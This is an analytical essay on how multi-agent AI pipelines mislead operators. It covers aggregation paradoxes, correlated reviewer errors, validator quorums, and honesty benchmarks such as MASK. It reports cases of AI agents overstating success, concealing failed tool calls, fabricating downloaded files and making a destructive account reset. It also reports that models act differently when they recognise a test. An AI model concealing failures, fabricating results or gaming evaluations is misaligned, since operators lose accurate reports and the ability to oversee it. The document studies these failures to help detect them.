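Chains and discussions do not always degrade information. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether five agents could reconstruct events that none of them had fully seen. In one of the 120 stories, a turnip moves from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. One character sees only the first move and another only the last. No character sees all three moves, but together they see enough to work out where the turnip is.

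Three teams, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, each worked through every story, for a total of 360 runs with honest agents. Before the agents communicated, no team had a majority for the correct location, and more than three quarters of the votes were "unknown". After the agents read one another's testimony, about 62% of runs had a correct majority. Three rounds of discussion raised this to 72.5%. Most of the other 99 runs ended without a consensus, which is a much safer result than a false assurance for an operator about to delete something.

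Helios also had honest agents and divided evidence, but it went wrong. The difference most likely comes from what the agents passed on. In the turnip stories, the whole group received each agent's testimony unaltered, and all five agents were trying to find the same fact. Their instructions also warned that an object might not have ended up where someone last saw it. At Helios, each agent rewrote the previous account to suit its own job. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so this explanation remains an inference from two quite different experiments.

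Becker and colleagues found a related asymmetry in favour of the truth. On the commonsense questions, giving one of the three agents a true passage produced 48–81% of the benefit of informing all three, while giving one agent a false passage did only 25–28% of the damage of misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on general knowledge questions, where one model did not show it.

Yan and colleagues also ran every story with a key witness who lied, and the share of correct majorities fell to 14.17%. In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, the key witness gave its false testimony and then left, so only honest agents discussed the story and voted. They reached a correct majority in about 31% of stories, compared with 77.5% when the witness left without testifying. The honest agents kept repeating the false claim after the witness had left. A stale log or a misread status could introduce an equally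 false claim without anyone lying, although the experiment did not test that.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Agents that vote do not need to read one another's work, so they have no summaries to garble. But the rule that combines their answers can create a different problem.

Suppose the company asks three agents to review the backup before anyone deletes the originals. They have to judge whether every record has been copied and whether the copies are readable. All three agree that deletion is safe if both are true and unsafe otherwise.

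| Reviewer | Copied? | Readable? | Safe to delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each agent is honest and consistent, their majority votes produce a contradiction. By two votes to one on each question, the group holds that the records have been copied, that the copies are readable, and that deletion is nevertheless unsafe.

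If the pipeline reports only the votes on the first two questions, the operator will read that reviewers confirmed both conditions and will reasonably conclude that deletion is safe, even though two of the three reviewers believe it is not. Nobody misreported anything, and no reviewer misread another's note.

Philosophers and legal scholars call this the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox. According to *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018), it originated in work by Kornhauser and Sager and by Philip Pettit, and List and Pettit then turned it into a general theorem. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) summarises their result that no procedure for combining judgments can always produce a consistent outcome while meeting certain minimal conditions. Roughly, the conditions are that the procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts every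 member equally, and treats every question by the same rule.

The problem arises when questions are linked so that three or more answers cannot all be true together, but any smaller selection of them can be. "Copied", "readable" and "not safe" form such a set, and a different majority can support each one. Some philosophers use the dilemma to argue that a group can hold judgments of its own.

A designer can avoid the contradiction by dropping the requirement to treat every question alike. The designer could have the agents vote on the conditions and derive the conclusion from the results, which would approve the deletion here, or have them vote only on the conclusion, which would block it.

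Neither way of voting is always better. Suppose each reviewer is right about each condition 80% of the time and all their errors are independent. If the backup is complete and readable, voting on the conditions wrongly blocks the deletion about 20% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 30%. If some copies are missing but the rest are readable, voting on the conditions wrongly approves the deletion about 9% of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 7%. A company that cannot recover deleted records should probably have reviewers vote on the conclusion and accept more delays. Whichever method the company chooses, the operator needs to know which question the reviewers voted on.

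### The Honest Quorum Problem

Three reviewers can also agree on everything and be wrong. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses systems in which components called validators check each proposed change and sign their verdicts. A change goes ahead once a quorum, the required number of validators, approves it. In the paper's opening example, several AI validators examine a request to give an account permission to change a live system. All of them see the same evidence, follow the voting rules and sign in time, and a quorum approves. But the change breaks a rule meant to keep the system's controls isolated.

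He and Yu call a validator "honest" if it follows the voting rules. This is a weaker standard than reporting what one believes, since a validator could follow every rule and still sign something it believed was false. But a sincerely mistaken validator is honest in both senses, and their results apply to it.

Engineers have long known how to design votes that survive some treacherous participants, which they call Byzantine. Traditional designs assume that all the others judge correctly. He and Yu drop that assumption and use five numbers:

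- N is the number of validators.
- f is the largest number that may be Byzantine.
- e is the largest number of rule-following validators expected to approve the same bad change.
- u is the largest number of rule-following validators expected to fail to support a good change, for example because they reject it or take too long.
- q is the number of approvals required.

The values of e and u are statistical estimates, so each comes with a small stated chance that the true number will be higher.

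q must therefore meet three conditions. First, it must exceed f + e, because Byzantine and mistaken validators can together supply that many approvals for a bad change. Second, two contradictory changes must not both pass. Any two groups of q validators share at least 2q − N members, and this overlap must exceed f so that it includes a rule-following validator, which would never sign both changes. Third, q cannot exceed N − f − u, because a good change must still be able to pass when the Byzantine validators withhold their approval and u others fail to give theirs.

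He and Yu apply these conditions to two invented committees of seven, each with at most one Byzantine validator. One consists of seven copies of the same model with the same prompt. The other mixes models from three families, with different prompts and sources.

| Condition | Seven copies (e = 5, u = 2) | Mixed committee (e = 2, u = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes fail: q > f + e | q must be 7 | q must be at least 4 |
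| Contradictory changes cannot both pass: 2q − N > f | q must be at least 5 | q must be at least 5 |
| Good changes can pass: q ≤ N − f − u | q can be at most 4 | q can be at most 5 |
| Workable quorum | None | 5 |

No quorum works for the committee of copies, because one strict enough to stop bad changes would also stop good ones. The mixed committee works only with a quorum of five. With a quorum of four, two groups that reach contradictory decisions might share only the Byzantine validator. With a quorum of six, the Byzantine validator and one honest mistake could block a good change.

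If every validator follows the rules, f is zero and the conditions become easier to meet. The mixed committee could then use a quorum of four, five or six. The committee of seven copies would still have no workable quorum, because it would need at least six approvals to keep out bad changes but could count on only five approvals for good ones.

The numbers are synthetic, and the mixed committee's advantage comes entirely from the smaller values of e and u that He and Yu assigned to it. They say that different brand names are not evidence of different errors, and that a company would have to measure e and u on tasks with known answers. Their example also accepts a 5% risk of exceeding each estimate, so the combined risk of failure could be as high as 10%, which would be far too high for a system that deletes customer records every night.

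Two of their theorems do not depend on the invented numbers. One covers any rule that decides whether to accept a change based only on who voted and how. If a set of votes is enough for acceptance, the rule must accept the change whenever those votes occur, and they could occur whether the change is good or bad. To do better, a system needs something besides agreement, such as a trustworthy test of the change, independent evidence, or a justified limit on how many validators will make the same mistake.

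The other theorem concerns copies. If some event makes a quorum of copies approve the same bad change, the chance of approving a bad change is at least the chance of that event. Adding copies does not lower that minimum. If the company had appointed seven copies of C to read "done" and "no errors", all seven might well have reported a complete backup.

### Why extra reviewers add less than expected

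The case for adding reviewers assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a fault 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will miss it only 2.8% of the time. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, extends this to larger groups. If every voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. But if the three reviewers always miss the same faults, the majority misses 10% of them, the same as a single reviewer.

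Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the output that most of the versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that high costs mostly limited its use to safety-critical systems.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They used 27 versions, which programmers had written independently from the same specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the experiment in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and reported that the individual versions were extremely reliable. However, more than one version failed on the same input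 substantially more often than would be expected if failures were independent.

When supporters of the method objected, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether versions fail independently. Their result shows that engineers cannot calculate the reliability of a vote among versions by multiplying the versions' failure rates. It doesn't show that such a vote is useless. The question is relevant again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program.

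Correlation sets a ceiling on what extra reviewers can add. If each of N reviewers is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between the correctness of any two, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share who are right as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When ρ is zero, this variance approaches zero as N grows, and the majority becomes dependable. It never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive, no matter how many reviewers are added. The formula also shows that a panel of N correlated reviewers is worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

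*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges on a panel, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A user who saw all nine judges agree would have had little reason to suspect an error on those 51 items.

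AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote discarded correct answers that only a minority of models gave.

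Buying models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, cites measurements by Kim and colleagues on more than 300 models. The models' errors were substantially correlated, even across providers and designs, and the correlation was highest among the larger and more accurate models. A company that picks the best model from each provider may therefore end up with reviewers that make mistakes on the same cases.

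Choosing models for measured differences works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels selected for diversity with others of similar ability. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the difference was often small. They gave 7.8 instead of 8.0 per 100 questions on one benchmark and 3.2 instead of 4.6 on another. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, came on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. There they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 and left 5.5 more unanswered. Much of the improvement came from disagreement that kept a wrong answer from getting a majority.

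Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Becker and colleagues describe a digital forensics test in which an examiner interpreted file timestamps using an unsupported premise about Windows 10. Most models confirmed the interpretation, although they had enough knowledge to dispute it. In the backup example, even a panel of very different models would have found B's log empty.

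## How can investigators tell a lying model from a misleading system?

C's message to the operator was false, and the operator deleted the originals because of it. An investigator who saw only that message and the 60 missing records might reasonably suspect C of lying. If C did lie, the company needs a different model or different training. But if C believed what it wrote, an honest replacement that reads the same two notes may well write the same thing.

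### Five checks

An investigator who has the pipeline's records, and preferably a way to rerun it, can make five checks.

| Check | Result that points to a lie | Result that points to the system |
|---|---|---|
| What information did the component have? | Evidence against its report had reached it | The evidence was somewhere else |
| Do its private reasoning or neutral answers contradict its report? | Yes, consistently | No, they agree with it |
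| Is the report true under the component's own reading of the status? | No | Yes, and the next reader took it differently |
| Does the falsehood disappear when someone clarifies the interface? | No | Yes |
| Does it disappear when one agent does the whole task? | No | Yes |

A model lies only if it disbelieves what it says, and only the check on reasoning and neutral answers addresses belief directly. The other checks mainly show how much of the falsehood the surrounding system can explain. A model can also lie within a badly designed pipeline, so evidence against the pipeline does not clear the model.

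Investigators can save work by first checking what information the model had, because this sometimes nearly rules out a lie. C had only two reassuring notes, so it had little reason to disbelieve its own message. But the check cannot prove a lie, because a model may receive a log of several thousand lines and overlook the one that matters.

A model's private reasoning is text it writes before answering, which its user normally doesn't see. If C had written there that some copies were probably missing but the operator wanted good news, the investigator would need little more evidence that C lied. The absence of such a passage is weaker evidence that C was honest, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer. The investigator can then restore C to the moment before its report, so that news of the loss can't affect its answers, and ask it neutral questions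 about the copies.

An investigator who judges a report by the component's own interpretation has to establish that interpretation from the component's instructions and earlier reports. Otherwise nearly any false report would pass the check, because most false statements are true under some interpretation.

The last two checks are experiments. The investigator could clarify the interface by replacing A's "done" with "the service has accepted 1,000 requests and some may still fail", and changing nothing else. Adding an instruction to be honest would test something different, and so would showing the operator a count of stored copies, since a lying C might stop only because the operator could now catch it. In the one-agent version, a single agent sends the requests, reads the log and writes the report. Each version needs many runs because a model's output varies. If the original pipeline misreports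 in 30% of runs, five reruns in a row would be clean about 17% of the time even if the change had no effect.

### A release that was not healthy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 describes a false report from the company's own engineering work. An employee deployed a software change and asked the model to monitor it. Mythos 5 reported that the first six minutes looked healthy, with "No error movement at all so far". An hour later it still saw no reason to reverse the change. It had been searching for one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type built up under different names.

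Mythos 5 made two more mistakes once the incident was obvious. First, it estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, when the true figure was around a million. It had relied on a log entry that requests normally produce, but requests that hung until the user gave up or until they reached a one-hour limit never produced one. Second, it blamed the release for an alert that had fired at 21:34, before the release went live. A subagent's note had correctly placed the alert about four minutes before the release, but Mythos 5 passed the note on without noticing that this timing ruled out the release as the cause. It corrected itself only when the user questioned the alert.

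Mythos 5 could have found the evidence against its first report, since it did find it later, but it had not looked at that evidence when it wrote the report. Its summary was true of the one error it had searched for, and it showed the user a count of zero for that error. But nobody would ordinarily take "no error movement at all" to cover only that error, so the report fails the check on the component's own reading unless Mythos 5 used the phrase very oddly.

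The excerpts Anthropic published contain messages but no private reasoning, so readers cannot tell from them whether Mythos 5 suspected other errors. Mythos 5 later wrote that its report had been wrong, but it had seen the other errors by then. A developer can also examine a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for some reckless or destructive actions by Mythos 5 and concluded that the model was aware the actions were transgressive. Anthropic's account of the release includes no such analysis.

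Giving the whole job to one agent would not have prevented the first two mistakes, because Mythos 5 made them on its own. A monitor that added up failures under every name might have prevented the first, though only a rerun could confirm that. On the published evidence, the model was careless and the monitoring tools made its carelessness more harmful. Anthropic classes the case as an unverified guess stated as fact, a problem that a Claude model identified in 41 of 886 everyday uses. It also tags the case "fabrication", its term for inventing details that the model never observed, but that tag doesn't establish what the model believed.

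### A secret that stayed in the mailbox

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash, asked it to keep the secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash's email program had no delete command, so Ash listed alternatives. One was to reset the whole account, which Ash warned "would delete ALL emails, not just one". It suggested that the researcher delete the sent copy instead.

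The researcher chose the reset. Ash asked for confirmation, ran the command and reported that the secret was gone. But the command had erased only the email program's local setup, so Ash could no longer read its mail. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

Ash's warning is the best evidence of what it believed. Ash gave the warning before the reset and listed it as a drawback while recommending something else, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The next day it published a post with the line "Nuclear options work", which fits the same belief. Its statement that the reset had finished accurately described what the command did, but its claim about the secret was false because it had misunderstood the command.

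Ash carried out the deletion alone, which rules out a handoff between agents as the cause of the error, but the handoff from the email program to Ash could explain it. An investigator could test this by changing the reset command to state that messages on the provider's server will remain. If Ash then stopped claiming that the secret was gone, the misleading command would be the likely cause.

Ash's report about the reset was most likely an honest mistake, although Shapira and colleagues do not claim this. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only that it behaved and spoke accordingly. An investigator could search their published logs of Ash's sessions for doubts about the reset. The case shows that such a report can occur, but not how often. In a revised text, they add that their setup did not follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran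 the agents.

### Reasons that contradicted the entry

Helios is a simulated company whose five agents lost track of the cause of an outage. The agents stopped a clock that should have kept running, and the reasons they recorded contradicted that change. Krishnan writes in Strange Loop Canon that if a human manager had paused the clock with such a reason, "we would call it misconduct".

The information check does not clear the agents, because all five could see the decisive evidence from about round 5. A contradiction between an agent's reasons and its official entry would also suggest a lie. However, the agents seem to have filed these reasons with the change, and a liar would normally keep the two apart. The action may simply not have followed from the reasoning. Krishnan compares the failure to "reasoning-action mismatch", a category researchers already use for agent teams.

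Other results point to the system as the cause. A single agent working through the same scenario did not drift. In an earlier scenario, where the correct use of the company's official controls was clearer, the team kept the clock right. This comes closest to testing a clearer interface, though the two scenarios may have differed in other ways. The single-agent result is ambiguous too, because merging the roles also removes any motive tied to a role, such as a finance controller's interest in avoiding a credit to the customer.

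To tell a lie from confusion, an investigator could ask each agent a neutral question, outside its role, about whether the outage had lasted long enough to require a credit. An agent that consistently answered yes but still recorded the clock as stopped would have made a dishonest entry.

### Comparing the report with the record

Researchers who study thousands of runs cannot investigate each one this closely. Many instead compare an agent's final report with the record of what it did. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, use this method to study "upward deception", in which an agent conceals a failure from the user it works for. They define it as

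Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report and τ is the full record of the agent's actions and observations. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only if the report indicates success and the record shows failure.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, use almost the same inequality but call the result "completion unfaithfulness", because they hold that nobody can infer intent from the record alone. They also ask a slightly different question about the record, namely whether it supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The difference shows up when an unsupported report happens to be true:

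| What C believes and reports | What happened | Lie? | Upward deception? | Completion unfaithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the backup is complete and says so | 60 copies are missing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Believes copies are missing but reports a complete backup | 60 copies are missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believes the backup is complete and says so | All copies exist, but C saw only the two notes | No | No | Yes |
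| Believes copies are missing but reports a complete backup | All copies exist, but C saw only the two notes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knows the backup is complete but reports a failure | All copies exist, and C has counted them | Yes | No | No |

Both definitions detect overstated success whatever its cause, so neither separates lies from other overstatements. Both count C's honest error because the inequality doesn't include belief, and both would also count Ash's report about the secret. Guo and colleagues accept that upward deception can arise "without any explicit objective to deceive", so their name for it implies more than their definition can establish.

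Their experiment comes closer to detecting deceit, because they placed an obstacle in each agent's way and checked whether the agent told the user about it. They gave 200 tasks to 11 models, now more than a year old, and had GPT-5 judge the results.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
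| The file lacked the necessary information | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| Only a similar file was readable | Used that file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| There was no download tool | Fabricated the file | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
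| The file did not exist online | Fabricated the file | 45.0% | 0–70% |

In these tasks, the agent had usually received evidence of the failure. In one log, the agent gave a specific dose after the line "Dose found: None". Guo and colleagues take such lines as proof that the agent knew. But the lines look like the output of a search the agent ran, so they are better evidence of what it received than of what it believed. The paper also offers an innocent explanation for some cases, which is that an agent may treat tool errors as minor glitches because they often arrive as brief text with no instructions.

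The fabricated files are harder to excuse. An agent that writes a medical record, saves it under the requested name and presents it as a download can tell from its own recent actions that it didn't download the file. It might still have thought a stand-in was acceptable for the exercise, and a neutral question could reveal whether it did. GPT-5 often wrote stand-in files too, but it labelled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest.

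They also changed the interface. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, so the agent had no permitted way to report that it could not open the file. When the researchers removed this rule for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. In a 2026 presentation of the work, Guo and colleagues describe giving an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure, which reduced unreported failures from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. The interface therefore accounts for some of the unreported failures, and for most of them in some tasks, but many remained after these changes.

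Xu and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to detect overstated reports from the internal activity of three small open models. The probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, while AI judges that read the agents' records reached 0.84 at best. When the probe signalled a high risk, the software instructed the agent to review its history and correct itself. This reduced the average rate of overstated reports from 56.9% to 16.3% across two models and three kinds of prompt.

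The probe is not a lie detector. It may respond partly to signs of a broken task, because every overstated report in its training data came from a task that the researchers had made impossible, while many of the faithful reports came from tasks with working tools. The corrections show that the agents often had enough evidence in their own histories to write a better report. They do not show whether an agent lied or was careless, since either kind of agent could correct itself when told to look again.

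Asking the agent to report its limitations, instead of giving it a neutral prompt, also cut overstated reports from 57.9% to 37.7% in one model and from 73.6% to 33.1% in the other. The request added no facts about the task, so ignorance cannot explain the overstatements it prevented, though inattention could.

### When checking would have been cheap

A critic could say that this is too lenient on careless agents. Mythos 5 could easily have searched for other errors, and C could have asked the storage service for a count. An agent that skips such a check and then gives an unqualified assurance seems less than fully honest, even if it believed what it said.

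The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation supports the critic. Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which includes not saying things without adequate evidence. The employee who read that the release was healthy could therefore assume that Mythos 5 had checked properly. Grice also explained how speakers convey more than they literally say, which he called implicature. Saul and other philosophers use this idea to distinguish lying from deliberate misleading, in which the speaker leaves the listener to infer the falsehood.

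A report can mislead about its evidence even when its author does not know whether the main claim is true. Suppose a user asks an agent for a dose listed in a file, and the agent cannot open the file and guesses. The agent may not believe that its answer is false, in which case the answer is not a lie. But the user will infer that the dose came from the file, and if the agent realises this, it is misleading the user about its source. If it writes "according to the file" while aware that it never opened the file, it is lying.

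An agent is less likely to make an honest mistake about its own checks than about the outside world, because it has a record of what it did. In another case from the system card, Mythos 5 warned that a new feature might use one customer's credentials for another, and called the choice of credentials "indeterminate". It had opened a session to test the problem but done nothing in it, and it later acknowledged that the word implied an observation when "we never looked". In a third case, it told a user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the workflow failed immediately. That would be a lie if Mythos 5 knew it had not run the workflow and understood the phrase in the usual way. But in the same message it named the checks it had made, which suggests that it may have used the phrase loosely.

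Skipping an easy check can be a fault in the component, and an unqualified assurance can misrepresent the evidence behind it, but neither shows that the component lied. Every report depends on something its author did not check, so if any skipped check counted as dishonest, the word would no longer distinguish being mistaken from lying.

Skipped checks deserve the harsher verdict when they amount to wilful ignorance, in which a person suspects an unwelcome fact and avoids confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the person must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Nothing published about Mythos 5 or Ash shows such a suspicion. The Helios agents failed in a different way, by disregarding evidence they already had.

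An investigator could test an agent for wilful ignorance by rerunning the task with increasingly strong hints of trouble while keeping the check equally easy. An attentive agent would check more often as the hints grew stronger, and a careless one might skip the check regardless. An agent that checked less often as trouble became likely would be avoiding knowledge, even if none of its reports contradicted a settled belief.

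Several cases remain mixed. The Helios agents and many of the agents that concealed failed downloads had evidence against their reports, but the records don't show whether they disbelieved what they wrote. Whether the "verified end-to-end" claim was a lie depends on what Mythos 5 meant by the phrase. The release report is mixed because the model's carelessness and the scattered error names both contributed, so an investigator who found one could easily stop before finding the other.

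## What do AI honesty tests measure, and what do they miss?

The company would still have lost the 60 records even if it had chosen the AI model behind A, B and C for its perfect score on an honesty test, because none of the three agents said anything it believed was false. Some honesty tests check whether a model lies under pressure, and others check whether it admits to gaps in its work. Neither kind usually checks what readers conclude from a model's report.

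### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to. It consists of 1,500 examples. The researchers published 1,000 and kept 500 private, so that they could detect models that do well only on examples they have already seen. Each example contains a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and the correct answer, which is that the rate was 11.4%. The test has four steps:

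1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal.
2. The testers ask the model about the same proposition three times without any pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers fit together.
3. A second language model reads all the answers and records which version of the proposition each one supports. It doesn't accept vague phrases like "some people say" as a clear answer.
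4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which gives the honesty score, and the belief with the correct answer, which gives the accuracy score.

| What the model says under pressure | What it says when asked neutrally | Lie? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
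| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Avoids the question | Above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Its answers conflict | No | No settled belief |

The correct answer affects only the last column, so a model cannot raise its honesty score just by being more accurate. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that the two scores can move in opposite directions.

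The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, for a score of 73.4%, but no model in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46%. The difference comes from evasive answers and from cases in which the model had no settled belief.

Ren and colleagues compared MASK's automatic scoring with their own labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements. In the clear cases, its answers about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's scoring 83.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that MASK detects statements that contradict a model's beliefs, and not just errors.

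### What MASK excludes

To measure lies cleanly, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that might change the model's beliefs, such as ones claiming that "new evidence suggests" something, because a model that repeats a false claim it believes isn't lying. In a pipeline, however, components change one another's beliefs at every handoff. C believed that the copies existed only because it had read "done" and "no errors".

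One kind of pressure prompt comes closer to C's situation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds in MASK, including "situation-provided facts", in which the model is privately given some facts and then encouraged to tell the user something else. A tester could adapt this to the backup by telling C that 60 copies had failed and asking it to reassure the operator. An honest C would refuse and pass the test. The same C would still mislead the operator when it received two reassuring notes, and this kind of test would miss that because it takes the supplied facts as given.

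MASK also covers only false statements, not omissions, so A's failure to mention the unwritten records would not count against A.

### Tests of diligence and disclosure

AI developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Some of these tests deal with carelessness and omission as well as lying. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, for example by asking why a successful backup failed, and the tester checks whether the model corrects the assumption. In a missing-context test, the model lacks a file or fact it needs and should report this instead of guessing. Testers can also give a model flawed results, such as a measurement from a broken instrument, and check whether its summary mentions the flaw.

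Other tests check whether an agent honestly summarizes its own programming work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), quoting Anthropic's system card of June 2026, gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since released newer models, but the size of the drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce this fault.

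Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is an obstacle that stops an agent from doing its work, such as a missing file.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models failed to mention such obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. So a model can behave better during a task and still report on it less completely. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. If an instruction is enough to make an agent mention a missing file,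 the agent had probably noticed the file was missing and either did not think it belonged in the report or preferred to leave it out.

In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a news report that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and warns that a doubled rate means little without the starting rate. A user could tolerate a rise from 1% to 2% but would have to check every report after a rise from 30% to 60%.

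*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, with comments, OpenAI's summary of the result. The summary refers to "known obstacles", which limits what the tests can reveal about a pipeline. An agent that hits an obstacle and leaves it out of its report has withheld something it knew. B did not know that the error log ran an hour late, so it had no obstacle to report and would have passed.

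Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra did, and Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. An agent that suspects its disclosure is being tested could report every obstacle during the test and fewer in ordinary work. Reading the agent's private reasoning may not reveal this, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

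Basing tests on real work can make them more realistic. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, and the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But these flags concern what the model did, so an agent can behave well in such a simulation and still write a note that a colleague would misread.

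### How perfect honesty can coexist with a 14% failure rate

Imagine a pipeline with five handoffs. At each one, the report supports the conclusion that the reader draws from it 97% of the time. If the handoffs are independent, the chance that all five are sound is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859,

so about 14% of runs contain at least one bad inference. Every agent reports exactly what it believes throughout, so a flawless honesty test would give each of them 100%. Averaging the five scores, or taking the lowest, would also give 100%.

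The 97% is invented, and the 14% result depends on several assumptions, including that the bad inferences occur independently. If they always occurred in the same runs, only 3% of runs would contain one. If they never occurred in the same run, 15% would, so 14% is close to the maximum.

The calculation also assumes that nobody catches a bad inference. If each reader caught and corrected half of its own, 98.5% of handoffs would be sound, and about 7% of runs would still contain a bad inference. An unsupported conclusion may also happen to be true. If only a third of the original 14% of runs ended with the user believing something false, the rate of false conclusions would be about 5%. Few companies would accept that rate for a job that deletes customer records.

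Testing each handoff separately can also make the pipeline look safer than it is. At these rates, someone who tested one handoff 30 times would have about a 40% chance of seeing no bad inference. Someone who ran the whole pipeline 20 times would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because every run uses all five handoffs. To keep the share of affected runs below 1%, each handoff would have to be sound about 99.8% of the time.

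### What a system-level test needs

To catch the backup failure, a test has to compare what the operator ends up believing with what happened to the records, and score each component's honesty separately.

The testers therefore need to know what actually happened, which is easiest if they set up the failures themselves. They could make the storage service accept all 1,000 requests and then fail on 60, and keep their own count of the stored copies. They should count when the operator reads C's message and again an hour later, since a report that was true when written can be false by the time someone relies on it. They should also include runs where every copy succeeds, because otherwise a useless pipeline that always warned of missing records would get full marks.

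The testers also need a reader. This could be a competent person who sees only the pipeline's output and doesn't know about the planted fault. It is best to ask first what the reader would do next, and only then whether every record has a copy, because the second question may arouse suspicion. For thousands of runs, a language model could replace the person if the testers have confirmed on a sample that it draws the same conclusions as people. This part of the test would also catch the variant in which C forwards "done, no errors" and no component writes a false sentence.

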